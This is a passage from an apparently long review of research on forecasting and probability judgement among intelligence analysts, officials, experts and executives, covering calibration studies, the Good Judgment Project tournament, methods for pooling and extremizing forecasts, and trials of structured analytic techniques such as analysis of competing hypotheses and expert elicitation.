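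Underconfidence can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose again that an operation is worth ordering only if a claim is more than 80% likely. If analysts say 75% when the true figure is 90%, the leader calls off an operation that should have gone ahead. Mandel and Barnes nevertheless think overconfidence will usually do more harm in intelligence work.

The Canadian record may make the analysts look better than they are. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts worded with "could" or "might", which they could not turn into numbers, and forecasts whose outcome was unclear. Counting the "could" and "might" forecasts as 50% guesses raised the average score only to 0.097, so leaving them out does not explain the result. The more serious omission is conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of all the judgements in the reports. A minister deciding whether to send weapons or impose sanctions mainly needs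 to know what would happen under each option, and the study has no evidence on how well analysts judge that.

It is also hard to say how difficult the questions were. An analyst can score well by predicting that stable governments will survive and that peaceful neighbours will not invade each other. Mandel and Barnes had experts sort the forecasts into easier and harder ones, and the analysts still did very well on the harder ones. But no outsider forecast the same events, so there are no other forecasts to compare theirs with.

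American estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons show how much one institution's accuracy can change. The political scientist Nicholas Miller scored 199 of these judgments, taken from National Intelligence Estimates made between 1957 and 1966, and published the raw figures in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*. Each National Intelligence Estimate gave the considered view of the American intelligence agencies, and a board of senior officials supervised it.

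| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates on the right side of 50% | 49% (of 43) | 87% (of 156) |
| Claims stated at 75% that were true | 35% (of 17) | 76% (of 33) |
| Claims stated as certain that were true | 43% (of 14) | 94% (of 31) |

In the 1950s the agencies were more overconfident than Friedman's officials, and most of their mistakes were false positives, in which they expected a country to seek the bomb and it never did. By 1960 they were close to well calibrated. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures, and the appendix addresses several other explanations. President Kennedy made nuclear proliferation a higher priority, but he took office only after the improvement. The first spy satellites were launched at about the time of the improvement, but they mostly photographed countries other than those on which the estimates improved. The agencies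 did not switch to vaguer language either, since the share of estimates too vague to score was, if anything, lower in the 1960s. The early figures rest on only 43 estimates, many of them about the same few countries, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the change is too large to be due to chance.

The improvement seems to have lasted. Miller found that 89% of the estimates in a 1974 document were correct, and a political scientist writing for Good Authority calculates that American and British assessments of nuclear programmes have been right well over 90% of the time. Continental European agencies were wrong half the time by the same count.

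More recent American reports look worse. Friedman cites a study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, who found that 99 forecasts from American intelligence reports published between 2012 and 2014 were poorly calibrated overall. The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to read them and say what probability each forecast implied. A third of the events that the analysts read as around 70% likely happened, as did 2 of the 22 that they read as around 50% likely. The reports, which several agencies had agreed on, show the same false-positive bias as Friedman's survey.

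The reports' wording was part of the problem. On about a quarter of the questions that had more than one reader, the readers' interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. A report that one trained analyst reads as 20% and another as 70% can't be well calibrated for both. The readers had also given their own opinions first, which influenced their interpretations to some extent. So the result measures how accurate the reports were as colleagues understood them, and the people who wrote the reports may have been more accurate.

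Stastny and Lehner also put the questions to a prediction market that intelligence staff ran on a classified network. The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, while the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports were off by 42. The readers' own forecasts, which they made alone before opening the report, were about as accurate as the market's. The American agencies evidently employed people who could forecast these events fairly well, but published reports that made it hard for readers to work out a good forecast.

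### Why reports and surveys might differ

Friedman's officials and the Canadian analysts differed in many ways that could affect their judgement. The officials answered dozens of questions in one sitting, on subjects from oil exports to the war in Afghanistan. The analysts were specialists on their regions and had time for research. They normally consulted other experts and government officials while drafting a report, and their managers reviewed every forecast.

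Mandel and Barnes favour accountability as the explanation for the analysts' caution. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers, and they knew that a mistake on an important question would have serious consequences for them. This fits the finding that they were most cautious when the stakes were highest. Psychologists have found in laboratory experiments that people are less overconfident when they expect to have to justify their judgements. Friedman also suggests that an organisation may curb its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it.

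Review cannot be the whole explanation, because the American estimates of 1957 and the reports that Stastny and Lehner studied also went through plenty of it. Unusually, the Canadian unit made its analysts attach numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts. That may have forced them to think harder about how sure they were, but nobody has tested this by having some analysts use numbers and others not. The unit removed the numbers before sending the reports to ministers and senior officials, who received only the words.

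The difference may also lie mainly in the questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. A survey full of difficult comparisons will make almost anyone look overconfident, while analysts who choose what to forecast can stay close to what they know. Friedman found much the same overconfidence in virtually every subset of his questions, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the questions all came from the same series of surveys. The Canadian analysts' results also count against it, because they were more underconfident on the harder questions, the reverse of the usual pattern.

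Friedman advises officials to treat a claim that seems 90% likely as closer to 60%, and to apply the same discount to other people's advice. That is sensible for a colleague's first reaction in a meeting, but a Canadian minister who applied it to the secretariat's reports would have underrated some very good forecasts. Leaders need to know the particular source's record, but they rarely can, because most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*). American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data, arguing that it would expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every cohort that Friedman surveyed said that feedback on their accuracy was new to them.

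### Political experts

The best-known evidence on experts outside government comes from Tetlock, who spent almost twenty years collecting and checking their predictions. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock gave the experts three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election, and they divided ten points among them according to how likely each was.

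Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 political scientists, economists, journalists and others. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, about 15% of the outcomes they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the outcomes they considered certain did not. The 27% is close to the error rate of Friedman's officials when they felt completely certain.

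Tetlock's experts beat undergraduates but did worse than simple statistical models. In Mandel and Barnes's comparison, the best of Tetlock's forecasters accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, against 76% for the Canadian analysts. Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability partly explains the difference, since Tetlock's experts knew their answers would stay anonymous. The two groups also answered different questions, so the comparison can't show that intelligence analysts know more about politics than professors do.

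### Finance chiefs

Chief financial officers are more senior than most of the people in these studies. Every quarter from 2001 to 2011, researchers at Duke University asked them to forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, over the next year. Each also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If they judged uncertainty well, the return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, reports that it did so in 36% of the 13,300 forecasts analysed.

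Those forecasts provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was predicting the same market return. In early 2008, none of the 280 respondents allowed for a fall as large as the one that followed. The sample effectively covers about ten years of stock-market history, including two crashes. The width of the ranges is better evidence. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of past annual returns, which anyone could look up, spanned 42.2. Only 3.4% of the finance chiefs gave a range that wide. Between 5% and 8% of those invited answered each survey, so they may not be typical, but the executives who didn't answer would have to be very different to overturn this result.

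The executives' forecasts were accurate on average, but they underestimated how far returns could stray from that average. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), which extends the data to the late 2010s, reports that the average forecast and the average return were both 5.0%, but the executives' hit rate in the newer surveys fell to 24%. *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs* (Barrero, 2022) found that American managers predicting their own companies' sales also weren't too optimistic on average but allowed too little for surprises. This mistake can leave a company so unprepared for a bad year that it goes under, even if its average forecast is right.

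Many of the finance chiefs answered repeatedly, so Boutros and colleagues could check whether they learned from their misses. They learned a little. After a miss, executives widened their next range by 2 percentage points on average, from a starting width of about 12. At that rate it would take 14 misses to reach a realistic width of around 40, but they adjusted less each time and had stopped adjusting by the ninth miss. The executives who began with the narrowest ranges, and so were the most confident, learned least. Executives therefore learn less from experience alone than from having someone score their forecasts and explain the pattern in their errors.

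This overconfidence may affect what companies do. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who forecast narrower ranges for the stock market also did so for their own firms' projects. Their companies invested more and carried more debt, and investment rose in the years after such an executive arrived. The researchers do not claim that the overconfidence caused this. A company that has already decided to expand may look for a confident finance chief.

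### Are elites different from the public?

It is reasonable to expect officials to judge uncertainty better than other people, since they have more practice and more to lose. Friedman gave a survey that one of the National War College cohorts had taken to 775 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table compares them with the officials and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the large forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run.

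| | True when they said 80% | True when they said 95% |
|---|---|---|
| National security officials | 55% | 62% |
| Mechanical Turk respondents | 55% | 55% |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 75% | 85% |

The officials did about as well as the paid respondents and much worse than the volunteers. The volunteers are a loose comparison because they chose to enter a forecasting tournament and answered different questions. The paid respondents are a better one, though the officials' figures cover every cohort, not only the one that took the same survey. A career in national security seems to have done little to improve the officials' sense of how much they know. Friedman has found similar overconfidence in undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals, according to Dartmouth.

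Other research on elites is more mixed. Friedman cites work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer showing that elites and the public often have similar psychological tendencies, but also studies that found biases in elites that are not prominent in the public. The evidence could be consistent if, as the Canadian analysts suggest, officials start with the same intuitions as everybody else and judge better only when their institution makes them slow down, consult colleagues and answer for the result.

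Friedman observes that the most senior officials would hardly ever use the formal techniques that junior analysts do. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, leading members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks. They relied on an intuition that the American military could easily stabilise the country once Saddam Hussein had fallen.

None of these studies measured how well presidents or prime ministers judge uncertainty. The nearest evidence comes from colonels, analysts and finance chiefs, and leaders could be better or worse than any of them. Leaders may judge better because they hear from more sources and have survived a long competition, but that competition may also favour the overconfident. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take big risks, which either get them fired or carry them to the top of the company,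 while cautious managers collect in the middle ranks. Something similar could happen in politics, where voters and party members tend to like certainty. Leaders could be tested quickly, at least on the kind of snap judgement that Friedman measured. A cabinet is smaller than the cohorts he surveyed, and running the survey, processing the answers and giving each participant individual feedback took roughly twenty minutes per cohort.

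## Can training, teamwork and pooling make forecasts more accurate?

Friedman's two-minute briefing made officials more cautious but hardly better at telling true statements from false ones. From 2010 to 2015 the US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), funded a much larger attempt to improve both. In its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers designed the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project.

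### How the competition worked

American intelligence agencies chose the questions, usually 100 to 150 a year. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Others concerned oil prices, missile tests and clashes between China and Japan. Each group recruited its own forecasters and devised its own way of combining their answers.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2,246 volunteers with whom the Good Judgment Project began. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two-thirds had postgraduate training, and 83% were men. Those who answered at least 25 questions in the first year received $150, regardless of accuracy. Leader boards also gave them a reason to care about accuracy.

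A question stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers at any time. The project scored each forecaster's standing answer every day and averaged the daily scores, which rewards people for being right early. Suppose an event happens after 100 days. Someone who said 90% throughout gets a Brier score of 0.01, while someone who said 50% for the first 50 days and 90% afterwards gets 0.13. (The project used an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The scores below are half the published ones, to match the scale used so far.)

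The project also ran experiments within the competition. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone, in teams or in a prediction market, to measure how each method affected accuracy.

### An hour of training

In the first year the project tested two courses of about 45 minutes each. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and to check that the probabilities of all outcomes added up to 100%. It resembled training that intelligence analysts already received. Probability training taught people to start from the base rate in comparable cases, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. Later versions combined the two and added some political science, but still took less than an hour.

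Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared trained and untrained forecasters in all four years of the tournament.

| | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.195 | 0.170 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.170 | 0.160 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.190 | 0.175 | 7% |

The gain was modest, but it appeared every year, and the training took each person less than an hour. The forecasters kept their advantage through tournaments of eight to ten months, whereas Friedman's officials took their survey straight after the briefing. Training improved resolution as well as calibration, so it did more than make people cautious.

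These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of training. Chang and colleagues counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. In the first year, that left 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups, and trained people generally attempted fewer questions. The cut-off may therefore have removed more of the less committed forecasters from the trained groups. Mellers and colleagues kept almost everyone in their analysis of the same year and still found a gain, so the cut-off can't explain the whole effect.

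In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which of the course's principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on comparable cases scored clearly better than the rest. The principles about powerful politicians and the norms of institutions made no detectable difference. Forecasters chose which principles to apply, so those who used comparable cases may have been better forecasters anyway. Even so, officials have more reason to copy the use of comparable cases than any other part of the course.

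### Working in teams

The project tested whether forecasters should be kept apart by having some people work alone, some work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some work in teams of up to 25 who shared news and argued on a website. Seeing other people's forecasts helped, and working in a team helped more. Teams did best even though the errors of people who work independently tend to cancel out in the average, while a group can follow its most confident member into the same mistake.

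Discussion may not account for all of the teams' greater accuracy, because team members also had extra training in explaining their forecasts and criticising each other's constructively. Within teams, people who commented more were somewhat more accurate.

In the second year, the project reduced the teams to at most 15 people and added teams of superforecasters, the top 2% of the first year's forecasters. The table gives the average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

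| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training helped forecasters in teams midway through the period a question was open, but not at the start or the end, so the benefits of training and teamwork don't simply add up. An intelligence agency whose analysts already discuss their forecasts should probably expect less from the course than the 6% to 12% improvement in Chang and colleagues' comparison.

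### Picking the best forecasters

The project chose 60 superforecasters, five from each of its twelve experimental groups, and put them in five teams of 12. Experts it consulted disagreed about whether this was wise. The superforecasters improved in the second year, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if their top scores had come from luck. They were about as accurate in a question's first week as people working alone were in its last week, which could give a minister weeks or months more to act.

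The superforecasters' success shows that forecasting involves skill, but it doesn't show how much of their second-year performance came from selection. They also had able colleagues and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. To separate talent from these advantages, the project would have had to leave a random half of its best people in ordinary teams. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) acknowledge the problem and ask how well the superforecasters would have done without the label.

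An agency could not have identified these forecasters from tests alone. People who scored higher on numeracy and reasoning tests tended to forecast more accurately, but Chang and colleagues' full statistical model, which also included training and how often people updated their forecasts, explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

### Pooling forecasts

The competition scored each group on a single probability per question per day, so each group had to combine its members' answers. The Good Judgment Project relied largely on prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. The simplest formula is an average. The project's best formula gave more weight to some forecasters, discounted old forecasts, and then moved the result further from 50%.

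Tetlock and colleagues report that the best pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of days. They beat the average of untrained people working alone by 60% and the other research groups by 40%. Better pooling improved on a plain average by 35%, while recruitment, training, and teams or markets each contributed roughly 10%. These figures have different baselines, so they should not be added together. But the largest gain evidently came from better pooling, which someone can do with arithmetic after the forecasters have written down their forecasts as numbers.

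The usual formula for the push is

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where $p$ is the pooled probability, $p'$ is the adjusted one and $a$ sets the strength of the push. An exponent of 1 changes nothing, and 50% always stays at 50%. With an exponent of 2.5, a pooled 70% becomes

$$\frac{0.7^{2.5}}{0.7^{2.5} + 0.3^{2.5}} = \frac{0.410}{0.410 + 0.049} \approx 89\%$$

and a pooled 30% becomes 11%.

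There are two good reasons to move an averaged probability forecast closer to 0% or 100%. One, described by Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is that the probability scale has ends. If the evidence justifies 95%, a careless forecaster can go too high by at most five points but too low by much more, so random mistakes pull the average towards 50%. Baron and colleagues note that the median forecast does not have this problem.

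The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose two analysts think an event has a 50% chance of happening, and then each finds a separate piece of evidence that favours it by 7 to 3. Each now forecasts 70%, so their average is also 70%. But someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, to get 49 to 9, or 84%. The formula gives the same answer with an exponent of 2. With three separate pieces of evidence, the right exponent would be 3. If both analysts had read the same report, the right exponent would be 1, because the second opinion would add nothing.

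*Aggregating Forecasts* advises anyone reading several briefings to check whether their writers relied on the same evidence, because agreement justifies extra confidence only when the evidence differs. Shared evidence may also explain why pooling formulas have generally done little to improve superforecasters' accuracy, since superforecasters already tell each other what they know.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives the freedom to choose the exponent as a reason for scepticism. That choice can change a decision. In the earlier example of a military operation that needed a probability above 80%, a leader would call it off if told the plain average of 70%, but go ahead if told 89%. Any exponent above about 1.6 would reverse the decision. If 70% was the right probability, reporting 89% on such claims also worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to almost 0.25, the score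 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

The formula can give badly wrong estimates for rare dangers because it pushes forecasts away from 50%. Suppose a type of accident has a 10% chance of happening in a normal year. Two analysts independently find different warning signs, and each raises the estimate to 30%. Each sign has moved the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.9. Applying that factor twice to the original odds gives a 62% chance. But the formula with an exponent of 2.5 turns the analysts' 30% into 11%, almost back to the normal rate, even though both found reasons for alarm. A pool that covers rare events should push forecasts away from the base rate instead of 50%.

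### Training working analysts

The project's volunteers forecast in their free time. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial video course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course took three to four hours and gave them repeated practice with feedback.

The course taught two main checks. In one, the analyst imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if an answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to the analyst's stated confidence. Someone who prefers the wheel is claiming too much confidence. In the other, the analyst assumes the answer is wrong and thinks of reasons why.

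Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities had more people, and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They were overconfident about the ranges, which contained the right figure only 56% of the time across the two tests, but they did much better on these after the course. They were already underconfident about the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so.

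Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final figure combines two opposite errors. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other, so Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence. The study had no control group, and most analysts took the second test within days, so it can't show how long the change lasts. Still, the result suggests that such a course could make things worse for the Canadian unit whose reports were already underconfident. An agency should find out whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it buys a course.

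A different kind of training may suit analysts better. In an experiment with 43 analysts, Mandel (2015, *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*) found that brief instruction in how to organise information made their probability judgements more consistent with one another. This reduces one kind of error, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

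### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts?

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters in the competition had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret intercepts. The claim became famous, and *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) still gave a margin of 25% to 30%.

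People usually support this claim with an unpublished study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues. The study compared the Good Judgment Project's best pooling method with a classified prediction market, where government staff and contractors with top-secret clearance could choose to trade. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

The research consultancy Arb objected that the two sides had pooled their forecasts differently (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*). When the project's forecasters traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts' market, but a simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) puts the advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically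 significant. The people who run Arb also wrote this second review, so the two reviews count as one opinion. One of them also helps lead a forecasting group, so they have no obvious motive to belittle forecasters.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler replied for Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's work. They conceded that nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that Goldstein's pool mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers. In their indirect defence, they cited the following year, when a market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the pooling method that had beaten the analysts by 34.7%. This is suggestive, but it links two sets of questions from different years, and finding no significant difference between two methods does not prove that they are equally accurate.

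The analysts' market is a poor stand-in for expert judgement because analysts may have been forecasting outside their fields. Christian Ruhl, commenting on Arb's review, noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Leaders also read written intelligence reports rather than the market's forecasts. Stastny and Lehner found the market more accurate than those reports, but Mandel (2019) disputes this in *Too soon to tell*.

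So the evidence that the project's methods work is stronger than the evidence that amateurs forecast better than analysts. An agency could apply the same pooling formula to its own analysts' forecasts. Arb's Misha Yagudin expects that this would have closed much of the gap between the two groups, but nobody has published a test of it.

Comparisons with specialists in fields other than intelligence also show small differences in accuracy. IFP describes a project in which experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert on 217 questions about infectious disease. Experts with forecasting experience did best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that in a later tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters and specialists did equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

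IFP still thinks the best forecasters are probably at least 10% more accurate than experts with no training in probability. But it also notes that American intelligence did better on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, warning of it from December 2021, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance above 50% only in mid-February 2022. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues for using forecasters and experts together, and the disease results support him.

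### From accurate forecasts to better decisions

The competition's questions had clear answers, usually within months, so its results don't settle 80,000 Hours' doubt about vaguer questions that look several years ahead. The volunteers could also skip questions they didn't want to answer, and they spent about four hours a week on the rest. A minister can't skip questions or spend that much time on forecasting, but can read a pooled forecast made by others.

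Even the best forecasters fail to predict some events a few months ahead. In September 2011 the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 0.66.

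Tournament scores measure very little of a forecaster's ability to judge rare disasters. If a crisis has a 3% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score only 0.0004 (0.02²) worse than one who says 3%, a difference too small for any realistic tournament to detect. But the crisis plan in the earlier example was worth its cost whenever the chance was above 1.7%, so a leader who believed the 1% forecast would wrongly reject it. A large improvement in accuracy, meanwhile, can be worthless to a leader if it doesn't change the decision. If an operation needs an 80% chance of success to be worthwhile, a leader would reject it whether the forecast was 40% or 20%.

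Nobody in the competition had to make a decision based on a forecast, and people who do may want something other than forecasts. Dominic Cummings was the British prime minister's chief adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the superforecaster Michael Story, whom IFP quotes, Cummings said that some of the most useful material he received was explanations of how the disease spread and what the government could do about it, rather than forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers wrote thousands of explanations for their forecasts, but the competition rewarded only the numbers.

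## Which structured methods of analysis have been shown to work?

In the forecasting tournaments, people answered precise questions that others had written. Officials more often have to decide which explanation fits conflicting evidence, how much a railway will cost, or which plan to adopt when nobody agrees about the future. Five structured methods address these tasks. Expert elicitation and reference class forecasting have done fairly well when researchers compared their results with the truth. Analysis of competing hypotheses, which American and British officials recommend to intelligence analysts, has mostly failed in trials. The other two, scoring the parts of a decision separately and robust decision making, are well reasoned, but there is little evidence that leaders who use them choose better.

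### Analysis of competing hypotheses

This is a method for choosing among rival explanations of the same evidence. Richards Heuer of the CIA designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. In outline, the analyst does the following:

1. List every plausible explanation and all the important evidence.
2. Draw a table with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. In each cell, rate how well the evidence fits the explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
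3. Remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well.
4. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The explanation with the least against it ranks as the most likely.
5. Check whether the ranking depends on one or two doubtful items, report it, and name future events that would cast doubt on it.

The fourth step can go badly wrong because it counts only negative ratings. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. One explanation has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and its rival has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The first scores −2 and the second −1, so the second wins, although four of the five pieces fit the first explanation much better. The rule discards supporting evidence even when, as here, it helps distinguish between the explanations. Analysts do have good reason to distrust supporting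 evidence that fits every explanation. The method also gives them no guidance on using base rates.

Heuer nevertheless called the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq, a 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. Officials wrote in a 2009 handbook that Heuer's method had proved highly effective with large amounts of data, but they cited no evidence, as Mandel and colleagues point out.

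Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the method and then used it on a puzzle. The others worked on the puzzle however they liked and took the course afterwards. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written working from the same trial.

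The puzzle was about which of a region's four tribes a captured man belonged to: the Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) or Dengo (45%). The analysts received twelve facts about him, such as which languages he spoke, and the share of each tribe that had each characteristic. Combining this information with the tribes' sizes, and treating the facts as independent, gives a 46% chance that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

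| | Used the method | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Named the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The difference in average error could be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that the method made analysts more accurate. Neglecting the tribes' sizes was a serious mistake, because someone who weighed all twelve clues perfectly but ignored the sizes would give the Acanda 36% and the Conda 33%, and so would choose the Acanda, which was actually the least likely tribe.

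The course did help analysts recognise which clues were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the clues' real value, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But how well they rated the clues was almost unrelated to how accurate their final answers were. Some reached conclusions that did not match their own tables.

A defender of the method could object that only five of the 25 analysts followed it by counting just the evidence against each explanation, as the course had taught them. Another 19 also counted the evidence in favour. So the trial tested the method as analysts use it after half a day's teaching. Dhami and colleagues reply that a tidy puzzle with reliable facts should have been easier than real intelligence work. Their argument is persuasive about weighing evidence, but the puzzle supplied all four explanations, so it could not show whether the method helps analysts think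 of one they would otherwise miss. Analysts needed to do that when they assessed Iraq's aluminium tubes, and a red team might also help them do it.

The method also showed no clear benefit in two trials with messier evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using vague phrases and informants of varying reliability. Those who used the method were no more consistent in their reasoning than those who did not. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave an abuse case to 159 people trained in judging witnesses' credibility. Participants supposedly hired by the defence put more weight on evidence against the witness than those supposedly hired by the prosecution, and the method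 did not significantly reduce this bias. The comparison group was already following the German standard, which requires experts to test alternative explanations, so the trial shows only that the method added little to that standard.

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more. If someone gives four explanations 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting five points from each brings it to 100%. Mandel and colleagues found that such corrections cut the average error by 35%, and that averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers cut it by 61%, from 23 points to 9. Much of that gain came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle, and averaging improved random numbers by a similar amount. Giving each of the four tribes 25% would have produced an average error of only 13.5 points, far lower than the typical analyst's. The analysts' averaged answer was more accurate still,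 which shows that they had some knowledge between them. Averaging the answers of two or three analysts gave most of the benefit, so an agency would need only a few people for this check.

A different technique has done better on the quality of written reasoning. In *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), groups of professional analysts drafted reports together using an online platform and the "Contending Analyses" technique. Their reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher on reasoning than reports analysts produced with their usual tools. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average report from the platform would beat about 91% of the ordinary ones. The trial can't separate the effect of the technique from the benefit of working in a group, and a well-reasoned report can still be wrong. But the result matters for a minister who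 wants explanations as well as probabilities, as Cummings did.

### Expert elicitation

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements. It is useful when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody has measured, such as how fast a new disease will spread. Asking one trusted adviser is quicker, but the adviser may be overconfident, and a committee may settle on whatever its most senior member thinks. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) recommends two procedures that reduce these problems.

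In the Delphi technique, experts answer questions privately. A coordinator then shows everyone a summary of the answers, usually with reasons, and the experts revise their answers, sometimes over several rounds. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, people can change their minds without embarrassment.

The IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi with more discussion. According to Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, each expert studies the problem alone and makes a private estimate. The experts then see the group's answers, discuss them with a facilitator, and each make a second private estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates, so the group doesn't have to agree. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true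 value lies within the range.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the procedure on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef into eight groups, and scored their answers once the events had happened. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and second-round estimates were better than first-round ones. But everyone used the same procedure, so part of the second-round gain may have come just from thinking about the questions again. The test was also narrow, with only 14 events, all on one reef.

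#### Weighting experts by their record

IDEA and Delphi usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke developed a method, often called the Classical Model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, known as "calibration questions". The organiser mixes these with the questions that matter. They come from the same field, and the organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each quantity, experts give three figures: a low one that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

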